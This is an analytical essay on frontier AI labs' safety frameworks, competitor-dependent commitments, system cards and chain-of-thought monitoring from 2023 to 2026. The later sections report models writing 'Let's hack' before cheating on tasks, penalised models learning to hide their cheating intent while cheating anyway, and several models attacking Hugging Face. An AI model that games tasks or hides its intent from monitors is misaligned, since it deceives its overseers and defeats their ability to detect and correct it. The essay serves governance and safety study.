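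Each of the three labs also attached its new safeguards to a new and more capable model, and none added the same protections to an old model because a rival had just done so. That is what one would expect if the labs' models were reaching the same ability at around the same time and each lab was applying its own threshold. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) records that, before safeguards were applied, the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold in at least one area other than loss of control. Meta added protections and released the model in July 2026, a year after the others. That timing fits a lab whose models reached the threshold later better than it fits a lab following its rivals.

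Rivals may still have had a small influence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proof that its model had crossed the threshold. Both said they were acting as a precaution, so both had some choice about when to act. A lab that adds filters to its model annoys biologists with legitimate questions and risks losing them to a competitor without filters. Anthropic's move in May reduced that risk for OpenAI in July. This kind of reassurance matters in a stag hunt, but its effect here is hard to detect because OpenAI might well have made the same decision anyway.

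The best evidence on whether the safeguards depend on rivals came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it would do only if they did the same. It put the ASL-3 protections in the first group, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps them there. Such a promise is easy to make, but Anthropic kept this one while withdrawing other unconditional promises. The first of the earlier tests was whether a lab would keep a practice if its rivals dropped it. By that test, Anthropic's biology safeguards look more like its own choice than a product of tacit coordination.

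### Adopting a policy and keeping to it

A lab can adopt a safety framework and quietly fall short of it. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic published a list of its lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do, such as letting it reason step by step or make several attempts. In one area, the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required.

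Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it is probably right about the three days. Weak testing is more worrying, because a test that misses a dangerous ability never triggers the safeguard. Rivals learned of the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them, in some cases months later. With delays that long, labs following a trigger strategy would have little timely information to act on.

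A lab can also change a commitment before it has to meet it. Anthropic responded to the late tests in part by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic described this revision as minor, and it may have been, but a rival that checked only whether Anthropic had met its standard would have missed the change.

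The chemical industry shows that firms can adopt a shared safety code without performing better than firms that don't. American chemical makers launched Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow codes of conduct on safety and pollution, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspections or explicit penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996, using the pollution figures that factories had to report to the government, and found that members improved more slowly. This is probably because a firm with a poor record could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and change very little.

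The nuclear industry's inspection body, INPO, went the other way. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how plant owners realised after the Three Mile Island accident that they were "hostages of each other", since one bad operator could ruin them all. INPO grades each plant and relies mainly on peer pressure. A plant has to belong to INPO to buy cover from the industry's mutual insurer, and a poor inspection can raise its premium. In one case INPO brought down a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the government regulator, which can revoke licences. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and argues for a similar arrangement there.)

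The frameworks of 2023 to 2025 had more in common with early Responsible Care. Labs published them voluntarily, no lab could inspect another, and a company that broke its own policy faced bad publicity at most. An important difference is that the first three labs to publish were among the leaders in safety research and weren't trying to repair a bad record. The comparison is less favourable to the companies that published only as the Paris deadline arrived.

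SB 53 now adds a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law doesn't make clear what counts as a violation. A fine of that size is small compared with the value of releasing a frontier model early. It may also encourage developers to write fewer and vaguer promises, since they can be punished for breaking them. Anthropic and OpenAI have each put their legal commitments in a separate compliance document, which leaves their main policies freer to be ambitious but may also make those ambitions legally unenforceable.

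The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, contains the most recent independent grades. It gives each company separate grades for its framework and for the risk assessments the company has carried out. The institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, but each grade is the average of seven outside reviewers' judgements.

| Lab | Framework | Risk assessments |
|---|---|---|
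| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | D− |

Mistral and DeepSeek, which have no framework, failed on both counts. The top three labs differ more in their frameworks than in their testing. Anthropic's framework earned a clearly better grade than Google's, yet the reviewers rated the two companies' testing the same. The reviewers set their own weights for the evidence, so small differences in grades mean little. Neither grade measures whether a lab followed its own policy, and outsiders still depend largely on the lab's own reports to find out.

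## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Several labs have reserved the right to lower their own safeguards if a rival is careless. These competitor clauses, which make a lab's commitments depend on what its rivals do, are the closest thing in the labs' safety frameworks to a written trigger strategy. Anthropic's clause originally promised strong safeguards for future models unless its rivals were lax. In February 2026 Anthropic reversed that default, and it now promises the strongest safeguards only if its rivals are careful or far behind.

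### From emergency exit to standing condition

When METR introduced responsible scaling policies in 2023, it suggested that developers include an escape clause in case cautious companies slowed down while incautious ones rushed ahead (quoted in Karnofsky 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). A company could use the clause only if it thought its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, such as lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

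Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a narrower exception. Williams and Freund quote its condition of an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was about to cause, through recklessness, a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Few ordinary competitors would have met that description. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, it promised to press the US government for regulation.

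A clause added to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in April 2025 lets the company adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge that it is changing its requirements, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If two labs both followed this last condition, they could not undercut each other in turn. But the condition only guarantees safeguards better than those of the laxest lab, so they could still be weak.

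Google DeepMind set a looser condition in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some protections for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. The condition could therefore apply if rivals simply didn't adopt the protections, even if they did nothing reckless.

Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, built a comparison with what was already available into the risk threshold itself. A model posed a critical risk if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model that gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere would not count. One careless release by another company could therefore relax Meta's standard without Meta deciding to lower it. By contrast, the limits xAI adopted in August 2025 were fixed test scores that don't change with other labs' releases.

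| Lab and date | What triggers the clause | What the lab may then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards and press for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other labs not adopting similar protections | Decline to adopt some protections |
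| Meta, February 2025 | Attackers can already get the same help elsewhere | Treat its model as below the critical threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A confirmed high-risk release without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements, but stay more protective than that rival |

### What Anthropic changed

Under its policy of May 2025, Anthropic could release a model that had crossed a capability threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. If it couldn't do that in time, it had committed to pause. Anthropic dropped this pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

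Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had also planned to protect its most capable future models against theft by states, and now only recommends this for the industry as a whole. It dropped its promise to make a documented case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, although it recommends something similar for the whole industry at a higher threshold. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some models that the company uses only internally. It also added a roadmap of non-binding safety goals, on which it grades itself.

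Anthropic described its reason as a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. If both say this in public, each has good reason to expect the other not to slow down.

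The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the same structure. Its Appendix A contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

The first applies when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

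The second covers careful rivals. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that same argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying its own work for as long as that takes.

The third, called "general upleveling", applies when a competitor takes a precaution that works significantly better than Anthropic's own and that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

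The first two commitments don't apply in a close race with mixed evidence about the other labs, because Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor proof that its rivals are careful. That is probably the most likely situation. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

Any delay under the first commitment is also temporary, because it uses up the lead that justifies it. A lab three months ahead can wait for about three months. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model also slows down until its rival catches up, but both labs then continue at a safe pace. Appendix A requires nothing of Anthropic once the rival has caught up, unless the rival turns out to be careful.

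Anthropic has made it harder for itself to quietly use its rivals as an excuse for taking risks. If it judges that the industry's models pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because its own add little to that risk, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to press for regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say in choosing the directors, must both approve the report.

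### Starting high and starting low

Under the old rule, Anthropic started with a high standard and could lower it if a rival seemed lax. Under the new rule, it starts with a lower standard and raises it if it can establish that its rivals are careful. Either rule can support a high standard, and both would lead to the same standard if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals, but they differ when the evidence is poor.

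Suppose Anthropic has three rivals, all of them careful. For each one, it has an 80 per cent chance of verifying that the rival is careful, a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging the rival lax and a 10 per cent chance of being unable to tell. The new rule requires Anthropic to verify all three, which happens with probability 0.8³, or 51 per cent. The old rule lets Anthropic drop the high standard if it judges any of them lax, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27 per cent. So Anthropic keeps the high standard 73 per cent of the time under the old rule and reaches it 51 per cent of the time under the new one.

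The quality of the evidence varies across the table. The figures are invented and are based on the assumptions that the three judgements are independent and that Anthropic lowers its standard whenever the old rule allows.

| Chance of verifying each careful rival | Chance of wrongly judging it lax | High standard under the old rule | High standard under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 94% | 86% |
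| 80% | 10% | 73% | 51% |
| 30% | 10% | 73% | 3% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the last row, Anthropic learns nothing about its rivals, so it keeps whichever standard it started with. More competitors make both rules less reliable. With five careful rivals and the original probabilities, the old rule gives a high standard 59 per cent of the time and the new one 33 per cent.

Starting low looks better when a rival really is lax. Suppose one of the three rivals is careless, and Anthropic recognises this half the time and wrongly verifies that rival as careful 5 per cent of the time. Anthropic then keeps the high standard anyway in 41 per cent of cases under the old rule (0.5 × 0.9²), but in only 3 per cent under the new one (0.05 × 0.8²). Keeping it is a serious mistake if holding back alone makes the world less safe, as Anthropic argues, but the public may welcome the mistake if the lab only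 loses money.

A bigger problem appears if every lab adopts the new rule. If two labs start without strong safeguards and each waits for proof that the other has them, neither will adopt them, even if the labs can see each other perfectly. Under the old rule, the same two labs would start with strong safeguards and keep them until one made a mistake. A mistake becomes more likely over time, though. If each lab has a 2 per cent chance of misjudging the other at every review, the chance that neither has done so after ten reviews is 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent. The first mistake is also hard to undo, because a lab that lowers its safeguards in error gives its rival a genuine reason to lower its own.

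Labs that start low therefore need someone to go first. Anthropic would do so if it had a clear lead. Otherwise a rival has to raise its standard in the hope that Anthropic will match it. With the payoffs from the first section, that rival earns 10 if Anthropic matches and 2 if it doesn't, compared with 6 if both stay low. It should go first if the chance p of being matched satisfies

10p + 2(1−p) ≥ 6, and so p ≥ 0.5.

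A single rival that Anthropic can verify 80 per cent of the time should take the chance. If Anthropic has to verify three rivals, the probability is 51 per cent and the gamble is barely worth taking. With four it is 41 per cent, and a rival does better to stay low. (The payoffs describe two labs, so this is only a rough guide to larger groups.)

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, doubts that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another lab's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. A lab that is behind may well prefer a race to joint restraint, because restraint keeps it behind. If joint restraint were worth 5 to such a lab instead of 10, it would need a discount factor of (16−5)/(16−6), or 1.1, to cooperate. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so no threat to resume racing would restrain it. Because the second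 commitment in Appendix A requires *all* relevant competitors to be careful, one such lab could stop it from ever applying.

### An honest condition or a broken promise

Karnofsky is enthusiastic about the change. He argues that the old policy distorted Anthropic's assessment of risk. Staff knew that declaring a model over the next threshold could force the company to pause, so they were under enormous pressure to conclude that it was still below the threshold. He doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but says he felt the pressure himself.

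Karnofsky's other main argument is about what he calls the grey zone, where a lab cannot show that a risk is low but has no convincing evidence that it is high. His example is Anthropic's biology safeguards. Nine months after switching them on as a precaution, and after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects that a lab which paused alone in such a situation would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm.

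He also thinks the old goals had become unrealistic. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. Protecting a model from the best-resourced states by then would have required pausing for perhaps several years, or restricting products enough to have a similar effect. He thinks it is better to set ambitious goals that staff can achieve, as the new roadmap is supposed to do.

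Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the rewrite at first but later came to view it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the pledge and explained why, which is the option they prefer.

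They still see a real loss, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and it might have prompted governments to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable will not have the same effect if the company releases the model anyway. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals. And they argue that if the underlying problem is collective action, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

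The harshest criticism concerned trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thanks the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its pledge, but insists that it broke a promise people had relied on. Mowshowitz also points out a change that is easy to miss when people speak of an "escape clause". The 2024 clause covered the case where a rival crossed a threshold first without adequate safeguards, whereas Anthropic is now willing to cross first itself.

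Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says in the same essay that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even if it later wanted to drop them. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he argues that a company should still be held accountable for breaking its promises, and that Anthropic benefited from these while they lasted.

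People at Anthropic concede part of this. Karnofsky accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that its pledge was binding, although the text always allowed revisions. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by Mowshowitz, says much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were, and that this reflected poor judgement.

The two sides are closer on the decision itself than their tone suggests. Mowshowitz reports that essentially nobody wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would, in a case where pausing made no sense. The two sides disagree about how much anyone should believe the next promise, and the new rule depends on belief more than the old one did. In the example of a single rival that Anthropic can verify 80 per cent of the time, if the rival thinks there is only a 60 per cent chance that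 Anthropic would honour Appendix A, the rival's chance of being matched falls to 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, just under the 50 per cent it needs before going first.

### Whether other labs followed

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without becoming more open in return. Karnofsky hoped those companies would copy the rewrite, including its reports and roadmap. He expected little harm if they admitted that they wouldn't pause alone, because he didn't believe any of them would have paused alone anyway.

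Later events partly fit the worry. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all revised their frameworks between April and June 2026, and several labs softened their pledges to pause during the year. But they may have been responding to the same competitive pressure as Anthropic, so the timing is weak evidence that they were following its lead. Not every change weakened a framework, since Google tightened security and Meta lengthened its list of risks. OpenAI, probably Anthropic's closest competitor, still has its April 2025 framework.

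Eleven companies besides Anthropic published frameworks, most of them with conditions for halting development, but nobody had tested those conditions in a case where halting would have been expensive. Thomas describes the substantive uptake at other companies as "somewhat limited". Mowshowitz considers a related defence of the rewrite, which is that Anthropic went first to get others to follow, nobody did, and it was right to admit this. Given the other companies' frameworks, the claim that nobody followed is too strong.

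### Crossing the threshold in November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market flotation that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. That threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so the announcement raised the question of whether Appendix A now applied.

Anthropic had changed the threshold twice since February. A model originally met it if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. In July Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold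 had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Outside evaluators had already found it hard to tell whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the announcement, METR found it plausible that they had done so by 15 July. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August report that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless leaned towards thinking that the models had not yet crossed it. When estimates fall this close to a threshold, honest people can easily disagree about whether a lab has kept a commitment that depends on it.

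Anthropic based its announcement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In a safety report published the day before, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the report concerns a single model, while the announcement concerns the direction of the company's research.

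Anthropic does not appear to have invoked Appendix A. In the filing it said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further. Its expectations may satisfy the first half of the commitment on leads, because that commitment also covers a model that it "will imminently develop". But Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which would be hard to find while OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength. The commitment on careful rivals requires strong evidence about every competitor in the same position, and no lab has published enough for that, so neither commitment seems to cover the announcement.

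Some consequences of meeting the threshold don't depend on rivals. At this stage, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious research on security. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer has to see the full version and comment publicly.

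There is little public evidence for the announcement. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic says the redactions are meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. That may be a good reason, but it exposes a weakness in any rule under which a lab starts with a low standard and raises it only when it can verify what its rivals are doing. Some of the best evidence of what a lab is doing would also help its rivals race.

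Anthropic slowed down a little on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's new steps as voluntary moves towards the laws it wants, which is different from carrying out Appendix A. According to Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is also delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

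The six-week delay was more than some observers had expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the original October filing that Anthropic would not pace itself alone, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company. In April Mowshowitz had also promised to admit being wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to count as an extended period. Rivals can't see Anthropic's internal schedule, so they can't easily tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

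### The cost to Anthropic's reputation

No one could fine Anthropic for rewriting a voluntary policy, so any penalty had to come from damage to its reputation. Mowshowitz regards public anger at broken commitments as the old policy's enforcement mechanism. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as sacred, but that reaction gave the commitments their force.

The most organised penalty came nine months later, when researchers and public figures issued a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news report, attributes the criticism of that race to the Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark.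 The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral pledge to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names by 24 November.

Investors hardly seemed to mind the delay. The Associated Press reported that the shares rose 17 per cent on their first day. They fell below the offer price the following week, but Parekh reports that they gained about 8 per cent in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that restraint pleased investors. The statement may matter more to researchers Anthropic wants to hire, since some have chosen the company because of its promises.

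It is also doubtful that the statement caused the delay. Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, and Anthropic may have planned its steps before the statement appeared.

A penalty of this kind can also fall on the wrong company. One reader of Mowshowitz's April essay was distressed that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than they punished OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. If critics criticize companies only for broken pledges, the easiest way for a rival to avoid criticism is to pledge nothing. In Han and colleagues' model of pledges, by contrast, a team that refused to pledge lost its rival's restraint.

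## A visible practice and a hidden one: safety reports and readable reasoning

Outsiders can penalise a lab only for lapses they know about. Two safety practices at frontier labs differ in how easily outsiders can detect a lapse. One is to publish a safety report with each new model, and anyone can check on launch day whether the report is there. The other is to avoid shaping a model's written reasoning during training, so that it remains a reliable guide to what the model is doing. Training happens inside the company, so outsiders usually learn of a lapse only if the lab reports it.

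### Three missing reports in 2025

Labs call their safety reports system cards or model cards. A typical card describes how the developer tested a model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, what it found and which safeguards it added. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta published cards before any law required them to. Three releases in the spring and summer of 2025 departed from this practice.

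| Model | Launch | Outsiders noticed | Who objected | What the lab did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Late March | Within about two weeks | Policy experts, later British lawmakers | Published a six-page card on 16 April and a longer report in late June |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | The next day | AI researchers | Published no card, but opened a web page of safety test results |
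| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | Within about a week | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, among others | Published a card dated 20 August |

At a White House meeting in July 2023 and an international summit in 2024, Google had explicitly promised to publish such reports, as Fortune (2025) pointed out on 9 April. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged was "inaccurate". According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company planned to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, after the family became generally available. But people had already been using the preview for about three weeks.

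OpenAI also disputed what the practice covered. A spokesperson said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch story excerpted by AllSides (2025), although the company had advertised it as better than some of its existing models. Schelling's advice about tacit limits applies to both arguments. A rule of "a card with every new model" leaves little to dispute, but "a card with every frontier model, once it is final" leaves room to argue about "frontier", as OpenAI did, and about "final", as Google did in the same month.

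xAI offered no argument at all. When Fortune (2025) asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed or would ever appear, the company did not reply. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" in a post quoted by Futurism. Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised it too, but Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* quotes him as saying that he had been reluctant to post because he worked at a competitor.

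Barak's reluctance helps explain why rivals seldom police each other. People can easily dismiss a competitor's criticism as marketing. Retaliating in kind would be worse, because if OpenAI stopped publishing cards, xAI would lose nothing and might benefit from its own omission looking normal. Marks and Barak posted as individuals, and neither of their employers is known to have acted against xAI. Both companies kept publishing their own cards.

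Outsiders noticed all three lapses within about two weeks. Under the detection-lag formula, delays this short should hardly matter, so slow detection can't explain why rivals did so little. Google and xAI both eventually published, and public criticism may have been part of the reason, although Google had said all along that more information was coming.

The lapses could also have spread from one lab to another. Meta's card for its Llama 4 model was about as brief as Google's, according to Fortune (2025). Dataconomy reports that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the trend a "race to the bottom". But the fact that several labs fell short in the same few months is weak evidence that they were copying each other, and the practice of publishing safety reports did not collapse afterwards. By November OpenAI was publishing safety results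 even for an incremental update. Its *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) covers two models whose safeguards were largely the same as their predecessor's.

A lab can also publish a card that reveals little about its testing. Bankston called Google's six pages "meager". According to Dataconomy (2025), AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford argued that so little information, released weeks after the launch, made it impossible to verify Google's safety commitments. Thomas Woodside, another critic, noted that Google had last reported on tests for dangerous capabilities in June 2024, for a model announced that February. Google replied that it tests its models before release even when it doesn't publish the details, which may well be true, but a reader of the card couldn't confirm it.

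### From custom to legal duty

California's SB 53, which drew on the labs' own frameworks, made this custom a legal requirement in January 2026. Developers must now publish a report by the day they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers can include all of this in a system card.

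The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so an argument like the one over GPT-4.1 would now depend on how much computation went into training the model. Usually only the developer knows that.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report covers the company's tests and safeguards and includes any reports from outside evaluators. It must also contain five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant test. These samples let the regulator judge how serious the testing was, which few public cards allow. Because the report goes to the AI Office, it does little to help rivals check on one another.

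Most of the leading labs now publish cards routinely. OpenAI (2026) kept correcting its card for GPT-6 Astra after launch, for example by replacing scores from a health test it had run with the wrong settings. According to Forkast, Anthropic has published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2. Google had a card ready when it launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Meta published an evaluation report on Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026.

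xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, is the exception. Forkast reports that it launched Grok 4.5 in July 2026 with no card and no safety test results, a year after the same omission with Grok 4. This doesn't prove that xAI broke the law. SB 53 does not require a document called a card, and xAI has signed the safety chapter of the EU code, so it may have sent regulators a report that the public can't read.

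OpenAI and Anthropic have kept publishing safety reports even though xAI has twice released a major model without one. By the first section's test, they probably have their own reasons to publish, such as customers who expect the reports. They now also have a legal reason.

### Why labs want to read a model's reasoning

Today's leading models work through hard problems in writing before they answer. In this text, called a chain of thought, models about to cheat on a task have written things like "Let's hack". *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why the text can reveal so much. A model can do only a limited amount of step-by-step reasoning internally, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results, much as most people need paper for long division. People can usually follow the text because models learn to write from human language. Developers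 have also tended to reward a model only for its final answer, which puts little pressure on it to make its working look good.

Labs have used this text to catch misbehaviour and find faults in their own tests. It also helps explain accidents. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026), Wildeford says that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways to work out how several OpenAI models came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

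The practice is to avoid rewarding or penalising a model for what its reasoning looks like. A model penalised for writing that it plans to cheat may stop writing it and cheat anyway. OpenAI published evidence of this in March 2025, which Mowshowitz quotes in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Training the reasoning directly could improve performance in the short run, but it did not eliminate misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against putting strong pressure of this kind on frontier models. A lab that ignored the advice might immediately get a better-looking product, but the damage would be hard to see.

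In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues turned this advice into a proposal for the whole industry. The roughly forty authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, all writing as individuals. They asked developers to devise tests of how far a model's reasoning can be relied on, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

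They did not ask for a ban on training the reasoning. They thought a developer could reasonably accept slightly less informative reasoning in exchange for a much better-behaved model, and that a firm commitment to preserve reasoning in its current form might get in the way of better safety methods. These are good scientific reasons for caution about a ban, but they leave the labs without a clear rule. "Never reward or penalise the reasoning" would be a focal point of the kind Schelling described, whereas "consider the effect on the reasoning" lets each lab decide how much effect is too much.

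OpenAI and Anthropic have since stated their policies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the paper, says the company has worked to preserve readable reasoning since its first reasoning models. OpenAI also urged other developers to preserve it in a study of scheming by AI models. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) states that the company does not train against its models' chains of thought, with two disclosed exceptions.

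Statements from other labs are harder to find. As of autumn 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI had not said whether they trained on their models' reasoning. Anthropic had described its practice for two models that autumn but not in the card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.5. Outsiders can see when a lab fails to publish a card, but if a published card doesn't mention how the lab treated the reasoning, they can't tell whether the lab broke the practice, kept it or forgot to mention it.

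### Lapses that only the lab could find

Both labs with a stated policy have accidentally broken it. In each case, the software that scored a model's work during training had access to reasoning that the lab had meant to keep from it.

| Lapse | Share of training affected | Chance that 100 random samples would include a case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
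| Claude Opus 4.6, a separate and smaller error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% |

Anthropic itself disclosed the largest of these lapses in April 2026. It affected office work, tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the model's reasoning. The same error had already affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

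Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, listed two more incidents in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One, the smaller error in the table, came near the end of Opus 4.6's training. The other affected Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid such training.

Redwood suggested that inspecting 100 random samples would probably have exposed the largest error, and the last column of the table gives the odds. Redwood also guessed that finding the error in the earlier models would have taken someone a few hours, and that setting up a process to prevent most such errors would have taken a couple of weeks. These lapses therefore look like carelessness rather than an attempt to gain an advantage. But an outsider couldn't have drawn the samples to check.

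OpenAI's lapse shows how little outsiders can see. In the same essay, Redwood praised the company for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of this kind of pressure. Soon afterwards, in May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made a similar mistake with several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the mistake by building an automatic check and running it on its past training. Redwood follows this question unusually closely, but it would have gone on believing that OpenAI had kept to the practice if the company had not run the check or had not disclosed the result.

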